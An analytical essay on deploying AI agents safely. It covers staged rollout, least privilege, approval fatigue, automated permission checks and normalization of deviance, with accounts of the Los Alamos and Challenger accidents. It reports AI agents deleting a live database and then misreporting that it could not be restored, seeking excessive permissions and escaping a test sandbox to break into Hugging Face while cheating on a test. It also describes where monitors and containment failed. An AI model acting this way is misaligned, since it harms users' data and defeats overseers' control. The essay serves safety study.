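OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra much faster. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to give the advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, then to defenders in a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refused such work. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first interrupt more legitimate work than it intended in the long run, and said it would adjust them later. The National Institutes of Health had likewise begun with strict rules for recombinant DNA and relaxed them as evidence came in.

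The ordinary version went to selected organisations on 3 September. The next day, it began to reach business customers and individuals who pay $100 or $200 a month, as Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Some subscribers on the $20 plan had it within days, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* notes that people on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, did not get it.

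A day is very short for a first stage. Even if the selected organisations had 50,000 users in total, a harm that affects one user in 10,000 each month would have had only about a 15 percent chance of appearing by the next day. OpenAI had also told subscribers to expect Astra "over the coming days", which set a timetable for the wider release but no condition for going ahead. Waiting customers added to the pressure. Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout* quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologising for a "messy rollout", and OpenAI compensated paying subscribers for each day they went without the model. The main precautions in this release were the tests and filters that came before it.

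OpenAI has since made its conditions more explicit. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after shelving GPT-6.1 over its behaviour in tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into research, use by the company's employees and external release, with a safety review before each move. Employees are therefore the first group of users, although they are more expert than most customers. The review covers the decision to release a model externally, but how quickly to widen access after that is a separate question.

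A business that receives Astra can stage its own rollout. OpenAI lets administrators restrict which websites and desktop applications Astra may use, so a company can begin with a few and add more after checking the results.

### What experts think of staged deployment

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. One was to begin with few users and applications and widen access as monitoring increased confidence in the model. Several experts thought this would reveal unforeseen risks early and give developers time to respond, and noted that other industries already do it. Others said that some risks appear only at larger scale or among more varied users, that malicious users could wait for the full release, and that missing a major risk could create false confidence.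 Uuk and colleagues recommended eight measures as priorities, including outside audits and incident reporting, but not staged deployment.

The survey is a better guide to the arguments than to how well staging works in practice. Only a quarter of the invited experts took part, and 8 percent of the participants worked in industry. Participants also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly choose their own stages, without such a regulator.

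The objection about malicious users is strongest when nothing changes between the first stage and the last. If defenders repair their software between stages, attackers who wait will find fewer flaws to exploit. The benefit depends on how many defenders are in the first group. One expert in the survey worried that restricting initial access would create inequality.

An OpenAI researcher made a similar point in April, saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI still limited that release at first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. In November it began offering a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers. By then some security researchers were complaining that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, according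 to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Attackers could already use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

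## Limiting what a tool can do and checking its actions

Starting with a small group limits how many people a fault can affect, but how badly it hurts them depends largely on what the tool can do. An assistant that can read a bank account but not make payments can't empty it. Developers, employers and users set permissions that determine what a tool can read, change or send. They also have to decide which actions a person should check beforehand. A check helps only if the person notices when something is wrong, and recent experiments suggest people often don't.

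### The Los Alamos deaths

In the 1940s, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico needed to know how much plutonium, in what arrangement, would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A core that is safe on its own can sustain one if surrounding material reflects enough escaping neutrons back into it. The physicists looked for the threshold by hand, adding reflecting material piece by piece while counters measured the neutrons.

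On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. As he moved the last brick into place, the counters showed that adding it would take the pile over the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction. He drew back his hand, but the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the pile. He quickly pushed it off, but he died of radiation sickness 28 days later. A guard who was not involved in the experiment received about a tenth of his dose. The laboratory then banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone but still let them do the experiments by hand.

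Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin used the same core to show a colleague how to do such an experiment. He was lowering a beryllium shell over the core, with his thumb in a hole at the top and a screwdriver propping up one edge, when the shell fell shut. He knocked it away "with hardly an instant's hesitation", according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. That stopped the reaction, but he had already received about four times Daghlian's dose, and he died nine days later. Seven other people in the room received smaller doses.

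*Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a report that Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, wrote a week after the accident. Slotin had offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that in that case he would leave, but he stayed because everyone trusted Slotin's ability and judgement. Schreiber denied that Slotin had been criminally negligent. The counters were running, none of the observers objected, and Slotin had put in wedges to stop the shell from dropping, although they failed. Malenfant, who worked at the laboratory fifty years later, was harsher, writing that familiarity had apparently led to contempt for the hazards.

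Schreiber did not expect new rules to prevent another accident, since the people in the room had nominally followed the existing ones. He recommended remote control wherever feasible, with a device to stop the reaction as fast as possible, because in this accident Slotin had to stop it himself. He also wanted to move people off these experiments as soon as they stopped being nervous about them.

The laboratory suspended all assembly by hand and in 1947 opened a site where operators worked from control rooms about a quarter of a mile away. People still made mistakes there. In 1952 two people independently made an error in the same calculation, nobody drew the graph that the rules required, and the machine assembled too much uranium. In 1957 an accident with a small reactor called Lady Godiva produced about 40 times as many fissions as Slotin's and damaged the reactor beyond practical repair.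 The operators were too far away for either accident to hurt them. In all, Los Alamos had eight accidents with reactors and critical experiments between 1949 and 1962, none of which killed anyone.

This record suggests that skill and familiarity do not replace a physical limit. But a limit works only while people leave it in place. In 1963 two men at the Soviet weapons laboratory in Sarov adjusted a remotely operated machine in person, using unauthorised attachments, with the plutonium still in it. The detectors that should have triggered the automatic shutdown were not running. Both men developed radiation sickness but survived. Malenfant's recommendations begin with the operators' experience and diligence, followed by at least two independent safety mechanisms.

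### Least privilege, test environments and backups

The nearest equivalent in computing to the distant control room is the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a person or program should have only the access that the current task requires. An assistant that summarises invoices needs to read them, but not to delete them or see the payroll. Permissions can also limit how much the tool may spend and how long its access lasts.

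An agent told not to touch a folder may still change it by mistake unless its permissions block access. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the agent had not followed an explicit instruction. Sometimes the model no longer had the instruction because the software had shortened the record of a long session to save space.

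Developers can limit the damage further by giving the agent a test environment, a copy of the system with no connection to the live one. If the agent deletes the test database, they can make another. The test environment should not contain real passwords or customer records, because the agent could still leak them.

Backups help when the agent has to work on the original, provided that it can't delete them too. Many programmers rely on Git, which records earlier versions of their files. But Git keeps this history in an ordinary folder, so an agent with access to a project can usually erase the project's history. Git also leaves out files that the programmer has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive or very large ones.

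Restoring a backup can't undo every action. An email can't be taken back once someone has read it, and a leaked password has to be replaced. A user can therefore let an agent edit backed-up files freely and review the changes afterwards, but has to block or check a message before it goes out.

### Why agents get broad permissions

Least privilege is easiest to apply when someone knows in advance what a task will require. A payroll program needs the same few records every month, but a coding agent may need to install software, read settings outside the project or run a program its user has never heard of. These needs may not be apparent at the start, so a user who grants too few permissions has to keep stopping to grant more.

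Repeated approval requests wear people down. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that approving everything defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Many products therefore offer a button that allows all similar actions in future. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that such clicks only widen an agent's permissions, which stay widened after the task is over.

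Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval prompts switched off.

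Agents can also ask for more access than they need. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, but an automated check stopped it. The role would have let the employee read the records, so a test of whether the task succeeded would not have revealed the problem.

### Damaged files and a deleted database

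Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports, which date from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the public pages where users report software faults. They confirmed harm in 158 cases. Another 49 demonstrated a way to cause harm, and the other 83 described a weakness without showing that it had any effect. The 207 cases of confirmed or demonstrated harm most often involved overwritten files (44 percent), followed by deleted files (39 percent) and leaked secrets (17 percent).

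In 42 percent of these cases the harm reached beyond the project that the agent was working on. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which also stands for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. In the reports that covered recovery, 40 percent of the losses were partly or wholly permanent and 31 percent were easy to repair. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

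In 80 of the 290 reports, one cause was that the user had let actions go ahead without approval. In 31, the approval prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

These figures cover only the cases that people chose to report, and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often agents damage files. People are also probably more likely to report losing a home folder than losing a paragraph. The reports are better evidence of how the damage happens and which precautions were missing.

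The best-known loss of this kind happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to an overly broad setting that let the agent change the live system during development work. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. If the company had done this earlier, Lemkin would not have had to rely on the agent to follow his instruction.

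Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, software that makes more of an agent's work reversible. It sits between the agent and the computer's files. It keeps every change in a temporary area until the user accepts it, and after each command it saves a snapshot the agent can return to. It asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a read.

The researchers tried YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, about 99 percent of the time, and interrupted the user less. Eleven tasks is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own product. The final review also depends on the user reading the list of changes, though the user has one list to read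 instead of dozens of separate requests.

### Approval fatigue

Asking the user for approval is one of the most common safeguards on AI agents. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. Users who are asked to approve many routine actions can stop paying attention to the requests, a problem called approval fatigue.

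Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This rate alone does not show whether users read the prompts, because an excellent reviewer might approve even more. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who judges every request correctly will approve 99.9 percent of them.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, which is more revealing. They may reject a plan just because they want something else, so this is not a pure measure of attention. But a plan describes the work in terms the user understands, and it appears before the agent has done much. A command in the middle of the task may mean little to the user by itself, and refusing it delays the whole task.

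### Anthropic's experiment

To measure whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a specially prepared environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

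Anthropic compared the testers with the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode", which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The agent may read and search files without a check, and edit files inside the project, where the user can usually undo changes. A second AI model checks most other actions. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the result. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

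The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
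| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either safeguard could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 of 1,053 (137 + 800 + 6), only six more than the automated check caught alone.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. At their usual rate of 13.6 percent, they would have caught about 16, so the dangers that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

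Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change. Fatigue seems to have made the testers worse, but it can't explain most of their failures, because they missed about five in six even early on.

Anthropic published these results on 7 August 2026 to justify making auto mode the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans a week later. The company chose what to test and report. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Real users would have to notice more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check.

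The experiment also measured only how often checks missed dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored perfectly despite being useless. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not necessarily permit the agent to overwrite the work's history.

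Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, in which the testers and the automated check judged the same commands.

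In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same plans. The company still sensibly advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, since even a small chance of missing such a change may be too high. But the experiment gives little reason to think that clicking through ordinary prompts would count as a review.

### How developers decide

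Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in mid-2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did much worse than these answers suggest, although they were different people doing different work.

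Three-quarters of the respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56 percent said they would never give an agent full control of a machine. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than make changes, and more than 80 percent were more willing to approve a request if the agent's access was clearly bounded or it was working in an isolated environment. These preferences fit the principle of least privilege well, but they are hard to apply to one request after another when the consequences of a command are not obvious.

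Programmers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A careful code review would not reveal that the agent had deleted a file elsewhere or sent a password to another service while writing the code.

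Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers.

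Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without scrutiny, such as destructive commands and access to secrets. These developers may just be more careful, but a list of exact changes also gives them something concrete to check.

All these answers are self-reported, and neither survey drew a representative sample. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing responses for problems such as being incomplete, duplicate or suspiciously fast. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how common a behavior is among developers, but they are more useful for showing that people who take one precaution often neglect another.

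### Rules written in advance

If people make poor decisions when an agent interrupts them, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

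One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model passed to them. The third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Group | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 |
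| AI model passed on some actions | 44 | 54% | 10.0 |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote their own rules got the least protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than for those who approved each action. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Yan could not rule out chance as the reason for their difference from the group assisted by the AI model.

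The rules mostly postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups.

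The AI model in the second group passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. A warning system that finds every problem can still provide little protection if the person reviewing its warnings usually approves the actions.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Participants may have been less careful than they would be at home, because they couldn't lose real money or privacy in the simulation. Yan also added some people to the group with rules after the random assignment, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable.

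The people asked to approve every action still blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, each in plain language, and more than a third were for unrequested actions. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among many technical requests. People may check better when requests are few and easy to understand, and when a good share of them should be refused.

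### Where human checks help

An automated check can create those conditions by removing most of the harmless requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous. If the check wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the harmless requests and has an 89 percent chance of flagging the dangerous one, the person would see about four harmless requests and probably the dangerous one. This is a rough estimate, because the two rates come from different tests. Yan's results suggest that the person might still approve the dangerous one, so some actions should be impossible to approve with a click. In Claude Code's auto mode, sending code or secrets outside is one such action. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

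The right control depends on whether someone can undo the action:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Read files for the task | The agent may see secrets | Allow chosen folders and keep passwords elsewhere |
| Edit or delete project files | The owner restores an earlier version | Allow it, then review all the changes together |
| Send a message | Nobody can make people unread it | Let the agent write a draft, and have a person send it |
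| Pay a supplier | The money may be hard to recover | Cap the amount and allow only known accounts |
| Change a live database | Customers lose service or data | Rehearse on a copy, make a backup and have a person approve the plan |
| Widen its own permissions | Every other limit may fail | Block it |

A person can contribute most before the work starts, by deciding which permissions the task needs and questioning the plan. In 1946, Schreiber proposed a similar check, in which the plan for each new experiment would go to several people, any of whom could veto it. After the work, a person can compare the complete result with the original request. Both reviews take time, but they come when the reviewer expects to stop and think.

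For the invoice assistant, the $2,000 limit on payments cut the expected loss from $1.2 million to $120,000. If users instead had to approve every payment but noticed only 13.6 percent of the wrong ones, the loss would still be about $1.04 million. An automated check that caught 89 percent would reduce it to $132,000, and with the limit as well, it would be $13,200. The detection rates are for computer commands and may be quite different for invoices, but the effect of the limit does not depend on them.

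The limit would also stop some legitimate payments, which a person could approve. If only three payments a week exceed $2,000, the approver has time to phone each supplier and confirm the account number, which is a better use of attention than glancing at hundreds of small bills.

An employer can test such a check by planting errors, as Anthropic did. Airports test their staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The employer could mix a few invoices with altered account numbers in with the real ones, make sure the altered ones can't be paid, and count how many the approvers catch. If they catch few, the employer should lower the payment limit until the approvers improve.

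## Keeping safety standards from slipping inside an organisation

A company can set a $2,000 limit on its invoice assistant's payments and still lose the protection through repeated exceptions. Suppose a manager allows one larger payment because a supplier is waiting. Nothing goes wrong, so the next exception is easier to approve. After a year the staff treat the limit as a formality, although nobody decided to raise it. Approval fatigue makes individuals careless, but a standard can slip this way even among people who read everything and discuss it in meetings.

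This is an example of normalization of deviance, which the American sociologist Diane Vaughan named and described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of its booster rockets. In the cold that morning the rings in one joint failed to seal it, and hot gas escaped.

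Engineers had known for more than four years that something was wrong with these joints. The design allowed for no erosion of the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, decided that enough of the ring was left and kept flying. They compared similar damage on later flights with what they had already accepted. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and NASA counted this as a safety factor of three.

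The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning because the rings were not supposed to erode at all. *Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft engineer on the OECD's AI policy website, quotes his complaint that NASA took the success of earlier flights "as evidence of safety". There had been only 24 earlier flights, and by the rule of three, that many flights without a loss are compatible with losing a shuttle on about one flight in eight. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, and its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

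In July 1985, after finding worse O-ring damage, a NASA manager imposed a launch constraint, which barred shuttle flights until NASA either resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. He waived it for each of the next six flights. The commission that investigated the loss of Challenger found that the senior officials who approved its last launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

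On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast temperature was far below 53°F (12°C), the coldest for any previous launch. NASA officials challenged their evidence in a teleconference. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this reversal of the burden of proof the defining symptom of normalization at NASA.

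The engineers had better evidence than they presented. When they compared O-ring damage with temperature, they considered only the flights with damage, some of which were in warm weather. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the commission chose the dividing line afterwards. Nobody at the teleconference made the comparison.

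### Why following the rules did not help

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had started with a suspicion similar to the popular story that they knowingly broke them to keep to their schedule. The managers documented the erosion, discussed it at formal reviews and issued the waivers through the proper procedure. On the last evening they demanded numerical evidence, as they usually did, from engineers whose warning rested partly on judgement.

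The schedule still mattered. Feynman wrote that NASA altered its criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" so that it could certify flights in time. This is consistent with Vaughan's account, since a deadline can affect which arguments people find convincing without anyone choosing to gamble with lives. Her account does not excuse everyone. Thiokol's managers knew that their engineers objected, and when Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, another manager signed it.

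If Vaughan is right, saving Challenger required someone to notice that the accepted amount of damage kept growing. In that case, punishing rule-breakers would not have saved the shuttle, and adding another form to fill in probably would not have either.

### Four mechanisms and the evidence from AI companies

Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms that let safety standards slip, and illustrate them with the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that all four are at work in the companies building the most advanced AI. Their evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

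Under production pressure, deadlines and competition make safety checks look like obstacles, until the people who want to wait have to justify the delay. Barkett and colleagues point to the rivalry between AI companies and between the United States and China, which gives companies a motive to hurry. They also claim that the burden of proof at AI companies has already shifted to those who want to wait, as it did at NASA. They cite four works for this claim, but three appeared before 2019 and so cannot show how today's companies make decisions.

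The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces part of a New York Times report on two employees who emailed executives because they thought the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Its reporters saw messages, but the workers who described what happened next were anonymous. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, publicly argued that the company fixes safety problems only when they emerge. He knew the company well, but his criticism is general and doesn't show how deadlines affected any particular decision.

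False assurance from past success is the belief that something is safe because it has not yet caused a disaster. Barkett and colleagues argue that each AI model that passes its tests and causes no catastrophe makes it harder to ask for stricter tests of the next. This is plausible, but their sources mainly show that tests miss dangerous behaviour, and the paper gives no example of a company that relaxed a test because earlier models had behaved well. A good record counts for less once the product or the conditions change, as with Waymo's mileage. Similarly, space shuttle launches in warm weather were a poor guide to the risks of launching Challenger on a freezing morning.

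Structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's terms, means that the division of work and the lines of reporting keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators had got used to handling small faults without reporting them, so nobody with the authority to act saw the whole problem. For evidence about AI companies, Barkett and colleagues rely largely on safety researchers who resigned in public, such as Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. These researchers knew their companies from the inside, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample. Leike's complaint that OpenAI put products ahead of safety was also about priorities, and leaders can have the wrong priorities even when they have all the information.

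The fourth mechanism is weakened independent oversight, for which the facts are easiest to check. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether their models have passed. Similarly, Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the regulator. But Barkett and colleagues describe AI governance as "embryonic", and oversight that never existed cannot have weakened, so its absence is a good reason for concern but weak evidence that standards have dropped.

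Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", since researchers resign and companies revise their policies when standards are slipping, but also when organisations are learning. To distinguish the two, Barkett and colleagues propose that future researchers check whether companies revise their safety policies after new findings about safety or after moves by their competitors.

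### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

Several small changes, each reasonable on its own, can also weaken a standard if nobody checks how they interact. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Chernobyl, where they say investigators found no single failed component to blame. Engineers had made seemingly minor changes to the control rods without keeping adequate records, and operators could run the reactor in ways its designers had not intended.

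In an AI company, one team may give agents access to a shared software library. Another may test what a model can do without the safeguards that customers get. A third may let agents work on a problem for days. Each team can show that its change is sensible, and a reviewer who looks at the changes one at a time will probably agree.

### The Hugging Face incident

All three conditions were present in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to do this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had improvised,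 and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The main source for what OpenAI's staff knew is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which describes several earlier signs:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents were still unaware of the board |
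| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using a board during a test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the shared software library, which had crashed | They took it offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they knew about |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
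| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to evidence linking the agents to the break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The industry also received a more general warning in May, when METR published a study of models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments.

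OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the environment, a barrier it relied on heavily. The tests ran without the safeguards that customers get, which made sense because OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do. They also ran without the automated monitoring of models' reasoning that the company used elsewhere, though monitoring need not have interfered with the measurement. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

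The barrier also had a gap that tests of each agent's separate environment could easily miss. All the agents used the same software library. As METR understands it, the library was not designed to stop its users from communicating, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could leave each other messages there.

OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day it wrote "could have". The summary comes closer to admitting that staff were at fault. Besides pausing some work, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who must be told about such signals and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue.

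The outside investigators could say little about why OpenAI's staff acted as they did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and excluded both the earlier incidents during training and its own investigation. It could also remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. METR disclosed that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, which are mainly about the agents.

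Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report includes no reasoning by its employees. That omission matters for understanding the decision of 27 June, which looks most like normalization of deviance because staff knew that the agents were doing something nobody had intended and let the test continue. Perhaps they had seen so much odd behaviour that it no longer worried them. They may also have misjudged one alert, or thought that stopping the test was somebody else's decision. Only their messages or interviews with them could show which explanation is right.

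The evidence for structural secrecy is stronger. OpenAI said that one team had seen the message board in May and that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it. The underlying weakness was not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

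In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the incident. The three say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The public evidence does not show who is right. The three also say the firings have had a chilling effect on their former colleagues, and staff who fear for their jobs may report less, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

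### Hindsight and cases chosen because they failed

Warnings are easier to recognise after an accident. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had ended judged that outcome more likely than people who did not know, and were largely unaware of this influence. Before January 1986, the O-rings were just one of hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. The alert of 27 June probably looked less important at the time than it does now, listed in a table that ends with a break-in.

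Records written at the time are the best protection against hindsight bias. Six months before the Challenger accident, Boisjoly warned in a memo that the O-ring problem could kill the crew. The launch constraint shows that NASA considered the problem serious before anyone died. Similar records from OpenAI would be more useful than its staff's recollections.

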